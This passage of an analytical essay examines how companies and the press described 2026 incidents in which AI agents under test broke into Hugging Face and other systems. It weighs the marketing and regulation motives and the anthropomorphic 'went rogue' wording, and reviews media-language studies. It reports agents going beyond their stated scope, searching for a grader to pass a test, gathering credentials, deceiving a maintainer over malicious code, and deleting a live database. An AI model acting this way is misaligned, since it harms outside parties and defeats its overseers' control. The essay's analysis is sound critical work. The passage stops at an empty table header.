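The wording of OpenAI's statement helps distinguish between these explanations. With these numbers, a company trying to flatter itself is four times as likely to make such a statement as one that isn't, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of self-flattery. The wording also makes staging slightly more probable, because anyone who staged an attack would presumably describe it with awe too.

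Readers can disagree about the inputs. Someone who thinks that even honest companies write this way, especially a day after learning what happened, might replace the 15% with 40%, which would put the flattering account at about 60% instead of 79%. Someone who thinks the incident was staged might say that the plotters would have the victim call the police to make the story convincing, and replace the 2% with 20%. That would lower the Bayes factor against staging from 20 to 2, but that reader would also have to explain why Hugging Face would risk lying to the police to promote another company.

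The pause in training that Alexander cites is evidence much like the police report. A pause is unlikely if the attack was staged and about equally likely under the other two explanations. The pause is weaker evidence than the police report because OpenAI is the one reporting it.

### What the companies gained and lost

If frightening incidents are good advertising, the companies should have benefited financially. Klonick, Bode and Newton all make claims about whether they did, but none cites sales figures, share prices or securities filings as evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in July, so they had no public share price to check. Strong sales later in the year would not prove much either, because the models were improving at the same time. A better test would compare new security contracts at OpenAI before and after 21 July with those at a competitor that had no incident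 to report.

Anthropic and OpenAI had something to gain from attention. Both needed new capital before going public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Experts and analysts told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. But the report mainly concerns September's warnings about humanity's future, which are a different kind of publicity from a company's admission that its agents broke into another company.

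The report quotes Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying that talk of unproven threats puts the industry in a more comfortable position because it turns the conversation away from awkward subjects. The report lists uncontrolled hacking incidents among those subjects, along with data centres, surveillance and military use. If she is right, talk of unproven threats draws attention away from the incidents, which the companies would like people to stop discussing.

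Hugging Face is the only new customer that critics name, and because it was also the victim, it is weak evidence of a successful campaign. Others doubted that the incidents would attract customers. Jake Williams of the research firm IANS, whom Klonick quotes, suspected a control failure at OpenAI and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are competing to see whose agents can go rogue*, Jones (2026) joked that the two companies were now competing to "shout the loudest about its own failures". The lawyer and security entrepreneur Ilia Kolochenko told him that the incidents "certainly do not increase confidence" in the companies. These are opinions about trust, and nobody quoted here measured how many customers left.

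The losses are easier to document, although several were temporary and some also served as publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI said in early August it was delaying a new model, Astra, because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders. A delay costs money, but by giving that reason OpenAI also advertised Astra's strength to potential buyers. It has since released the model. Anthropic had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing its own breaches. It later resumed testing with new security rules, according to Kobie's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

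When the Associated Press asked in September what the companies had to gain, an OpenAI spokesperson mentioned the company's pause in training as a sign of its care, according to ABC News. This doesn't refute Alexander, since a company would hardly stop training just to have something to tell reporters. But a company can later get good publicity from a pause that set it back, as it can from a real failure.

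A reputation for dangerous models had already led the government to intervene. In June, before the July disclosures, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, according to Klonick. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Neither company could sell the affected models in the meantime.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to block further work on the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. The lawsuit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, so any advertising value in those warnings came with a legal risk. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed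 break-ins by their agents.

These losses make it hard to believe that anyone would choose such an incident to sell software. The companies may still have tried to make their failures look better, because a company facing investigations and anxious customers has more reason than usual to do so.

### Rivals and officials on each other's warnings

AI companies accuse one another of using alarming incidents as advertising. In April 2026, after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Three months later, critics made much the same accusation against OpenAI. Altman knows how the industry sells its products, but he had a competing product, and outside tests later found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting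 software flaws.

Government officials have made a broader accusation. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for leading AI companies in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term means that an industry takes control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often by hindering smaller competitors.

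Sacks had been more specific in October about a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. The objection is reasonable, because a fixed limit covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could address it by raising the limit over time. Sacks also wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to the true frontier companies. He isn't neutral either, since venture capitalists make their money from startups.

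In September he had offered a different test of the companies' sincerity. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) summarised his view that they should slow down if they thought it necessary and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted to discipline the industry through liability for harmful products instead of a system of government approval. But a company can believe its own warnings and still refuse to stop alone. Alexander estimates that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because its staff and money would go elsewhere. One would expect a request for common rules both from a worried company and from one that wants to hold back its competitors.

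Karpf criticizes Amodei without assuming that he is lying. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Others on the left share this concern. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. All three objections would hold even if every incident report were accurate.

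A stronger claim is that the incidents themselves served the lobbying. In *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, published in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Hussain (2026) wrote that the order of the July disclosures suggested a "well-orchestrated PR campaign". She cites a New York Post report in which industry insiders said that OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold the incidents to win rules against future competitors. The insider she names, Abhi Kumar of Voice AI, thought the events looked like a failure to secure a test environment, which is not evidence of orchestration. The order of the disclosures also has a simpler explanation. The victim reported first, and OpenAI's admission then prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.

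If the companies wanted favourable regulation, they had gained little by early October. In late September, Trump had signed an agreement setting out voluntary steps and largely letting the companies police themselves, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). Self-policing is convenient for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not keep out smaller competitors. The bill that two members of Congress presented the day after OpenAI's July disclosure would have applied only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, the reverse of what the regulatory capture theory predicts.

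In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) expects many protectionist AI laws in 2027. Such laws would support his view if their costs fell mainly on small or foreign competitors and the companies that had raised the alarm supplied their wording.

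## Whether it is accurate to say an AI "went rogue"

On 23 September 2026 the AP Stylebook posted a reminder on X that artificial intelligence systems "do not think, feel, want or understand", and told writers to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. "Went rogue", which many reporters had used about OpenAI's agents that summer, is language of this kind, and it could be inaccurate even if no company profited from it.

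*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) quoted objections from employees of three leading AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot from *Transformers*, as mourning and loving. He wrote that people routinely use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of thinking that excludes a solver of Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, is a bad one.

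Ball, Rozenshtein and Shevlin all work for companies that benefit when the public believes their products understand things. That is a reason to be cautious about Ball's claim, but Rozenshtein's and Shevlin's objections would hold even if the products were unimpressive. Landymore's headline presents the dispute as being about whether AIs have feelings, but none of the three says so in the replies he quotes.

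### A claim about minds and a rule about words

The AP's post combines a factual claim with advice on wording. The claim covers four verbs, and the evidence differs for each.

The AP's case is strongest for the word "feel". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a more recent survey, AI researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and a 25% chance that they would by 2034.

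"Think" and "understand" are harder, because people disagree about what the words require. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. Some people would call this a modest form of understanding, but Freire and colleagues answer that such representations don't settle whether a model understands anything in the human sense. Ball's mathematical example shows that a system can do work for which people need thought, but the AP could reply that the system does it in some other way. The Stylebook's editors therefore stated as fact something that specialists still dispute.

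Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* cites AP guidance that reporters should describe a system's function and performance, name its makers and identify the people it might affect. A writer can follow this advice without having an opinion on whether machines have minds. Good court reporters take similar care even though nobody doubts that defendants have minds. They describe what a defendant did and attribute any account of the motive to a lawyer or witness.

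Shevlin's example suggests that one can also accept the AP's claim but reject its rule. But filmgoers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, while most newspaper readers don't have comparable knowledge of AI agents and so may not know how literally to take the wording.

The AP's own reporters had found the advice hard to follow. In July, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that the technology "apparently decided on its own" to target Hugging Face. The wording breaks the rule, but it also told readers that no person had picked the target, which is true and important. A reporter who deletes "decided" needs another way to convey this.

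### Substitutes for human words

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist, and Nanna Inie, who studies how people interact with computers, sort humanising language into six categories and offer replacements for many common terms.

| Category | Common wording | What Bender and Inie suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | artificial intelligence; goal; hallucination | probabilistic automation; success condition; undesirable output |
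| Emotion | a model "struggles"; a user "coaxes" it | no substitute, because they hold that computers have no emotional states |
| Communication | chatbot; answer | conversation simulator; output |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students"; AI agent | "the students used ChatGPT"; probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |
| Human roles | tutor; co-creator | words for tools or products that people use |
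| Names and pronouns | Claude | Anthropic's conversation simulator |

"Success condition" is one of their better suggestions because it reminds readers that somebody set the condition. In the July test, OpenAI's scoring rewarded a correct flag. But the agents were also trying to fool a grader that did not exist, so a reporter would still need a separate word for what they were working towards, and the ordinary word is "goal".

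Other substitutes lose information. "Undesirable output" could also describe accurate instructions for making a poison, so it doesn't tell readers that a chatbot made something up, as "false statement" would. Bender and Inie like "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" partly because its acronym sounds disgusting, which makes it useful for mockery but not for news reports. They concede that some of their phrases are clunky, but think the extra effort of using them may make people think about what the technology does.

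A more serious problem is their rule that writers should assign agency to the people who use a system. The rule works well for students using ChatGPT, but for the Hugging Face break-in it produces "OpenAI used its models to break into Hugging Face", which implies that somebody at OpenAI intended the break-in.

The tests at the UK's AI Security Institute raise the same difficulty. In the most serious case, according to Ahmed, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by inventing online identities and using them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The institute said it had not specifically prompted such behaviour. A reporter who wrote that the testers used software to deceive the maintainer would be wrong. Writing only that the software produced text under several names would be accurate, but it would leave out the text's purpose, which was to get the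 maintainer to approve malicious code.

### The missing people

Eryk Salvaggio objects more to what a story leaves out than to its verbs. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he uses the phrase "system from nowhere" for an account that focuses on the machine and omits the decisions that produced it. He lists several such decisions by OpenAI, which removed safeguards, set tasks that no model had solved, connected the sandbox to a service that could reach the internet, and did not monitor the run. He calls the result "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash'". He also dislikes the figure of 1,200 agents, because they were mostly copies of one model and could repeat one mistake 1,200 times.

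The list is broadly right, although the agents had to exploit an unknown flaw to get through what he calls an open door. Many news stories omitted these decisions. A reporter can fix that by including them while still reporting what the agents did.

Salvaggio himself quotes a transcript that makes the agents' part hard to leave out. An agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Salvaggio explains such text as a pattern of language that training has rewarded, produced without a mind. That may be correct, but readers would still want to know that the system stated the limit before exceeding it, because it means stating a limit in the instructions is not enough to enforce it.

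Anil Seth warns that talk of "going rogue" makes control harder, which is plausible if such talk leads investigators to look for the wrong cause. Anthropic made roughly this mistake in July, when it took what its models had written about their situation as proof of what they believed. But when METR examined what OpenAI's agents were trying to do, it found that many were looking for the grader, a useful finding for the developers of the next test.

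An explanation that avoids human terms can also be wrong. Ahmed quotes Seth as telling the BBC that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", but nobody had told Mythos 5 to put a malicious package in a public software library. Seth's explanation was close to Anthropic's own account at the time, much of which the company has since withdrawn.

Anika Collier Navaroli, who answers journalists' questions about technology in the Columbia Journalism Review, argues against saying that an AI "escaped containment" by telling a story about a young relative. The child got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, having learned on an earlier trip that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. Navaroli thinks reporters who borrow such phrases from AI companies help hide the human design behind a system's flaws.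 She advises them to ask experts, including colleagues with degrees in statistics or computer science, and to read critics such as Salvaggio and Bender.

Her story shows how inflated the vocabulary can be. It is an odd argument against agency, because she credits the child with "a ton of motivation", and children do have goals. The child also logged on to a network meant for hotel guests, while OpenAI's agents took over another company's servers.

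### The case for "rogue"

In finance, "rogue" has an established meaning that fits the July events fairly well. A rogue trader makes trades that the bank has forbidden, often to earn it money or to hide a loss. Calling a trader rogue doesn't imply that the trader set out to harm the bank, or that the bank is blameless. In 2012 Britain's financial regulator fined UBS £29.7 million for weak controls that had allowed one trader to lose $2.3 billion.

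*On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, similarly calls the incident an early example of an AI system going rogue because the agents got into Hugging Face's networks "without the knowledge or approval of any human". It also says the AI "escaped" only in a limited sense. The agents reached the internet, but the models did not copy themselves out, and their weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers.

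Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, would reserve the word "rogue" for agents that break a restriction. He was writing after OpenAI disclosed further cases in which agents had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. He saw no sign that the company had restricted them from doing so. But the lack of a restriction doesn't authorise an agent to act, just as a trader with an inattentive manager isn't authorised to bet the bank's money. In the Hugging Face case, the agents did have a restriction, because their instructions limited them to one target.

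Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues that the claim that an AI "didn't go rogue" is no reason to relax. *Going rogue* (Häggström, 2026) responds to Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, who told Live Science that the models "didn't develop their own agenda" and that calling them rogue risked attributing motives to them without evidence. Häggström accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts, but compares the case to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making paperclips, and it consumes everything people need in order to make more of them. That machine could also be said not to have gone rogue, because it never replaces its goal, yet it causes a catastrophe by pursuing that goal and treating everything else as material.

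Häggström is right about that inference, which is a common one. But his argument doesn't show that "rogue" is the better word, and Buckley never claims in the remarks Häggström quotes that the models are harmless. The paperclip thought experiment also isn't evidence about real systems. The closest evidence is that some of OpenAI's agents gathered access and credentials for one another. Theorists who use such thought experiments had predicted behaviour like this, since access helps with almost any goal.

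In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, reject the paperclip idea itself. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice when circumstances had made its instructions absurd, and would question them. In their view, language models can't do this. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue a story already under way but cannot make its plan their own. They therefore interpret apparent rebellion as a sign that a system has reached the limit of its ability.

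The transcripts only partly support Archer and Suhendra. Some of OpenAI's agents questioned the plan, although this seldom changed what the group did. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the objections were just part of the story, but then their theory would be difficult to test, because any amount of questioning in a transcript could count as extending the story. They do agree with Häggström that a system can be dangerous without being a rebel.

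### Predicting an agent by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way to use words such as "wants" and "believes" without first deciding whether a system has a mind. An observer treats the system as if it were rational, works out what it should believe given its information and what it is aiming at, and predicts that it will do whatever serves that aim. Freire and colleagues give Dennett's example of a chess program. Supposing that the program "wants" to protect its queen is usually a more practical way to predict its next move than studying the machinery.

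Knowing how the machinery works is even less help in predicting what a language model will do. The code mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and it is the same code whether the model is writing a poem or stealing a password. An engineer could calculate the next word from those numbers, but that would be running the model rather than predicting its behavior. Knowing how developers trained the model helps somewhat more. If they rewarded it for finding flags, an engineer could expect it to look for flags, but not necessarily to look for them at Hugging Face.

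Suppose an observer had known on 10 July that the agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, that they expected a grader to check their work, and that Hugging Face might hold records showing how the grader operated. The observer could have predicted that the agents would try to get into Hugging Face, and that if one login failed they would try another. The second prediction is useful to a defender because closing one security hole stops a program that follows a fixed script, but may only delay an agent that looks for another.

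The method works badly when a system isn't rational enough. Nobody would have predicted the agents' incoherent and repeated commands by asking what a sensible burglar would do.

Predicting an AI's behaviour from its beliefs also fails when the observer attributes the wrong belief to it. Mythos 5 wrote that the internet it could see must be a simulation. An observer who thought it believed this would expect it to become more careful as signs that the internet was real became clearer, but in Anthropic's later experiments it hardly did. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless, which predicts its behaviour better than the stated belief does.

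Observers may also add motives that the evidence doesn't support. A human burglar might resent the victim, fear arrest or plan another burglary. Saying that the agents "were looking for the answers" implies none of these motives, but saying that they "went rogue" can suggest rebellion, and a rebel would presumably misbehave in other settings too. OpenAI found that such attacks could become far rarer under the settings of its public products, which is evidence against a general rebellion, though OpenAI is the only source for this finding.

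Even perfect predictions might not settle the dispute with the AP. Freire and colleagues stress that adopting the intentional stance assumes nothing about what a system really is. Dennett went further and argued that any system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts has beliefs in the full sense. People who accept his view will doubt the AP's flat statement that AI systems do not want anything, while people who think wanting requires feeling will see no problem with it.

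### Who answers for what nobody ordered

Many critics are more concerned with blame than with philosophy. Heidy Khlaaf, interviewed in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, calls talk of the models' autonomy or intent a "convenient framing" that absolves OpenAI while making its products look extremely powerful. Mathematician Ann Dooms argues in a column for VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, that humanising language shielded OpenAI's "serious technical blunders" from scrutiny and even earned the company admiration.

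Some people who say an AI "went rogue" still blame the company. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) reports that the agents "went rogue" and criticizes OpenAI for taking "so little responsibility". Marius Hobbhahn, who told Scientific American that the behaviour was definitely rogue, also said of companies that build AI, "You have to be able to contain it." The phrase excuses the company only when a writer names the AI and leaves the company out, which is easy to do in a headline.

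A company can also excuse itself with mechanical language. When Anthropic called its own break-ins closer to an operational failure, it admitted a mistake in the test but largely cleared the models it sells. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses both vocabularies in its title. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that a complex, tightly connected system will produce sooner or later, however careful its operators are. A company could use that idea as an excuse too, by blaming complexity instead of the machine. But Perrow thought society should give up some technologies if their accidents were both unavoidable and catastrophic.

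Tangermann (2026), in *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down*, asks whether companies are liable for systems that they seem unable to control fully. In other fields, the law has often held people responsible for things they could not fully control. Under the traditional common-law rule, for example, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it gets loose and hurts someone, even if the keeper took every precaution, because keeping a tiger is a choice. Courts may or may not treat AI agents similarly.

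OpenAI had also lost control only in a limited sense. It did not direct what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, but it had decided to run the test, weaken the safeguards and leave the transcripts unread. It could presumably have shut the agents down at any time, since the models were running on its own computers. After the alarms of late June and early July, it had reason to expect trouble. Saying that the agents acted outside OpenAI's control is therefore a poor defence, because the company has to answer for that loss of control.

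Criminal law is harder to apply. The security expert Marc Rogers, quoted in The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?*, said that if people had made the same hacking attempts, there would be "clear and vigorous prosecution". A victim suing for negligence would not have to prove intent, but hacking offences generally require someone to have intended the access, and METR found no sign that anyone had ordered it. Reporting that OpenAI hacked a rival does not establish that intent.

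Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent had a login problem, found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume that held the live customer-facing database. PocketOS was using agent software from Cursor, a model from Anthropic and storage from a cloud provider. The AI researcher Kate Crawford, whom Ahmed quotes, calls the resulting confusion "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, business client and user can each blame another.

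Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. If regulators and courts take that position, none of the companies in such a case can blame the agent, but they would still have to work out how to divide the blame among themselves.

### Four ways to write one sentence

Douglas Wood suggests in *When AI 'Goes Rogue,' Who Is Accountable?* (In Business Phoenix) that anyone who reads that an AI "went rogue" should ask who gave it its objective, tools, access and authority. The following versions of a sentence about the July break-in differ in how much they help readers answer those questions.

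| Version | What it gains | What it loses | What it commits the writer to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models went rogue and broke into Hugging Face. | It is short, and readers learn that the models exceeded their limits. | The test, the weakened safeguards and the people who arranged both | A broken limit and, for readers who take "rogue" to mean rebellion, goals of the models' own |
| OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. | It is shorter still and names the company that has to answer for the event. | The fact that no person chose the target | An intention at OpenAI, for which there is no evidence |
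| Software that OpenAI was testing produced outputs that led to unauthorised access at Hugging Face. | It makes no claim about minds. | The agents' persistence and what they were looking for | Very little, though readers may imagine a single glitch |
| AI agents that OpenAI was testing with weakened safeguards broke into Hugging Face for information that might help them pass, though nobody had told them to. | It includes the company's choices and the agents' actions. | Brevity, and the warnings that OpenAI missed | A purpose, which rests on the agents' written reasoning, and the absence of an order |

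The fourth version is the most accurate, but it also makes the most claims, so it needs the most evidence. On 21 July, reporters' only source for the agents' purpose, and for the claim that no one had ordered their actions, was OpenAI, so they should have attributed both to the company. METR's August report supported OpenAI's claim that there was no order but found its account of the agents' purpose incomplete.

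"For information that might help them pass" still describes the agents as pursuing something, so a strict follower of Bender and Inie would object to it. The phrase is defensible because it closely follows the transcripts and leaves open whether the agents wanted anything in the way people do. It won't fit in a headline, but an editor could use "AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face without orders", which is only three words longer than Fortune's headline about models that went rogue.

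## How news articles describe what AI systems do

Critics of incident coverage usually quote a handful of headlines, which can't show how common the wording is. Researchers have tried to measure this across thousands of articles, but different teams have used different rules for deciding when a sentence treats a machine like a person. The articles they analysed date from 2024 or earlier, before the break-ins of 2026, so the results are mainly useful as a record of earlier coverage.

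### AnthroScore

*ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on the English use of "he" or "she" for a person and "it" for a thing. If "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of the word for the machine, the rest of the sentence probably treats the machine as a person.

To score a sentence, the researchers hide the words for the machine and ask a language model called RoBERTa how likely various words are to fill the gap. They add up the probabilities of the human pronouns ("he", "she", "him" and "her") and, separately, those of the non-human ones ("it" and "its"). The score A is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

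A = ln (probability of human pronouns ÷ probability of non-human pronouns)

A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. A score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as non-human ones, and −1 means the reverse. A collection's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

The Fortune and TIME headlines about the Hugging Face break-in can serve as examples. The probabilities here are invented.

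| Headline with the machine hidden | Human pronouns | Non-human pronouns | Ratio | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [hidden] went rogue and hacked Hugging Face | 0.36 | 0.12 | 3 | 1.1 |
| How OpenAI Lost Control of [hidden] | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −3.0 |

The rest of the probability goes to words the method doesn't count, such as "hackers" or "they". The average for the two headlines is −0.95.

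A high score means that a sentence resembles sentences about people, not that it is false. "Hacked" would probably raise a headline's score because people usually do the hacking, but the agents did hack Hugging Face. One high-scoring example from Cheng and colleagues is a news sentence saying that language models "don't actually think", while one of their low-scoring examples credits AI models with the ability to mimic human cognition.

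The researchers scored the abstracts of 601,964 papers in computer science and statistics, published between 2007 and 2023, and compared them with 13,719 headlines, including the opening lines, from news articles that cited those papers. They counted only sentences with technical terms such as "model", "system" or "algorithm", which left about 950,000 from the abstracts and 3,000 from the news. The news scored higher than the abstracts overall, in each of the ten largest research fields, and when compared only with the papers that the articles cited. The paper shows the gap in a chart but does not state the averages.

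The researchers checked their measure on 300 randomly chosen sentences, whose average score was −3.28. At that score, non-human pronouns are about 27 times as likely as human ones. News headlines could therefore score well above that average and still describe machines mostly as things.

Abstracts and headlines also serve different purposes. Researchers write that they "propose" or "present" a model, which makes the model the object of the sentence and tends to lower the score. The verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". Some of these are short ways to report what a system did in a game or test.

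Journalists may exaggerate what researchers write, but researchers increasingly use anthropomorphic language themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that anthropomorphism scores rose over the years in abstracts, with no significant rise in news headlines. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied the same measure to newer papers. Among abstracts of papers that mention large language models, the share with anthropomorphic language rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

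### Before and after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news from the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with news from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 high-traffic, free news sites in the United States, Britain and India, and extracted 49,120 sentences containing that term.

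The researchers used frame semantics, a theory in which a word calls to mind a typical situation, or frame, with fixed roles. "Warned", for example, calls to mind a warning, with a speaker and a topic. (This kind of frame is different from the framing of a news story.) Software labelled the frames and roles in every sentence, so the researchers could count how often AI was in the role of speaker or thinker.

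After ChatGPT came out, phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became more common in the sentences that the researchers read by hand. But the share of all sentences that humanised AI, by describing it as speaking or thinking, fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. This was partly because many articles in 2022 had shown readers what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. Sentences of this kind made up more than a fifth of the humanising sentences before the release and a far smaller share afterwards.

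The share of sentences in AI articles that used humanising language fell slightly, but the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011 because news sites published over six times as many articles about AI. An ordinary news reader would therefore have seen much more of this language.

Alarm about AI grew faster. The researchers took 200 sentences containing words about danger from each period. Two of the researchers independently judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One found that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Many of the new worries were specific, such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to the risks of AI also roughly doubled. Alarm increased in these articles while the share of humanising sentences fell, though critics often treat alarm and humanising language as one fault.

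The same two researchers agreed much less about humanising language. They sorted sentences into four levels, from none to strong, and chose the same level for 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The researcher trained in computer science more often saw an ordinary technical term where the social scientist saw a human trait. Because the two disagreed so often, small differences in counts of humanising language mean little.

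The method would also have missed much of the language in news coverage from July 2026. It looked for descriptions of AI speaking or thinking, not breaking in. It also required the term "AI" to stand almost alone, so "AI agent went rogue" would not have counted.

### The Washington Post on LaMDA

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, thought the company's language model LaMDA might be sentient. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022) compared the wording of that story with that of Google's research paper on the model.

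They distinguish three levels of language. Non-anthropomorphic language describes the software correctly without suggesting human abilities. Ambiguous language, such as "the model learnt the data structure", is also correct, but a layperson could misread it. Explicitly anthropomorphic language wrongly credits the software with human abilities. They consider Google's paper mostly non-anthropomorphic, with a few ambiguous passages. They quote five statements from the Post that they consider explicitly anthropomorphic, though they call its account of the debate over AI ethics balanced.

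Some of their verdicts are harsh. They object to the statement that Lemoine "noticed the chatbot talking about its rights and personhood" because "talking" implies agency. But the sentence describes what Lemoine noticed, and "talking" is the usual word for what a chatbot appears to do. The article openly attributes two of the other statements to Lemoine, including his remark that LaMDA had told the reporter what she wanted to hear. A newspaper can hardly report Lemoine's belief that LaMDA is a person without using words that usually describe people.

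Their objection is stronger where the Post wrote in its own voice that the AI "was able to change Lemoine's mind" about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. They point out that bad weather can change someone's mind too, but that saying an AI was "able" to do it suggests that it tried.

Only one of the two authors sorted the sentences, and they acknowledge that someone else might sort them differently. Comparing one article with one paper also can't show what newspapers usually do. The ambiguous category is still useful for editors, because newspaper readers may misread "learnt", which an engineer will read correctly.

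### Studies since 2025

In more recent studies, the press stands out less. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied AnthroScore to 2,254 American news articles about language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. Most scored below zero, meaning they generally described the models as things. TikTok and Reddit users described the models in the most human terms. One wrote, "my chatbot cares about me".

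About 79% of the articles mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as false answers. But fewer than 3% explained how a language model generates text or how that differs from looking up a fact, and replacing verbs that normally describe people would not have added that explanation.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether the press is gloomier about AI than about other subjects. They took 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to rate the tone of each article and summarise its moral.

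About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But about 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were negative. This is good evidence that much of the negativity in the AI coverage is the normal tone of North American news.

North American stories about AI were also more likely to carry a cautionary moral, by 15.1 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' tone. The 5-point gap is harder to interpret because warnings are usually negative, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the caution they were trying to measure.

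### Eight headlines from July 2026

The table lists eight headlines about the Hugging Face break-in to show what a count of incident coverage would have to record, but they are not a representative sample. *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026), an explainer for the security company Bitdefender, quotes three of the headlines to show how alarming the coverage was and doesn't name the outlets. The other five are included because their wording varies. The table leaves out subtitles and anything after a colon.

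| Outlet | Headline | Grammatical subject | Words for the event | OpenAI's part in the headline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
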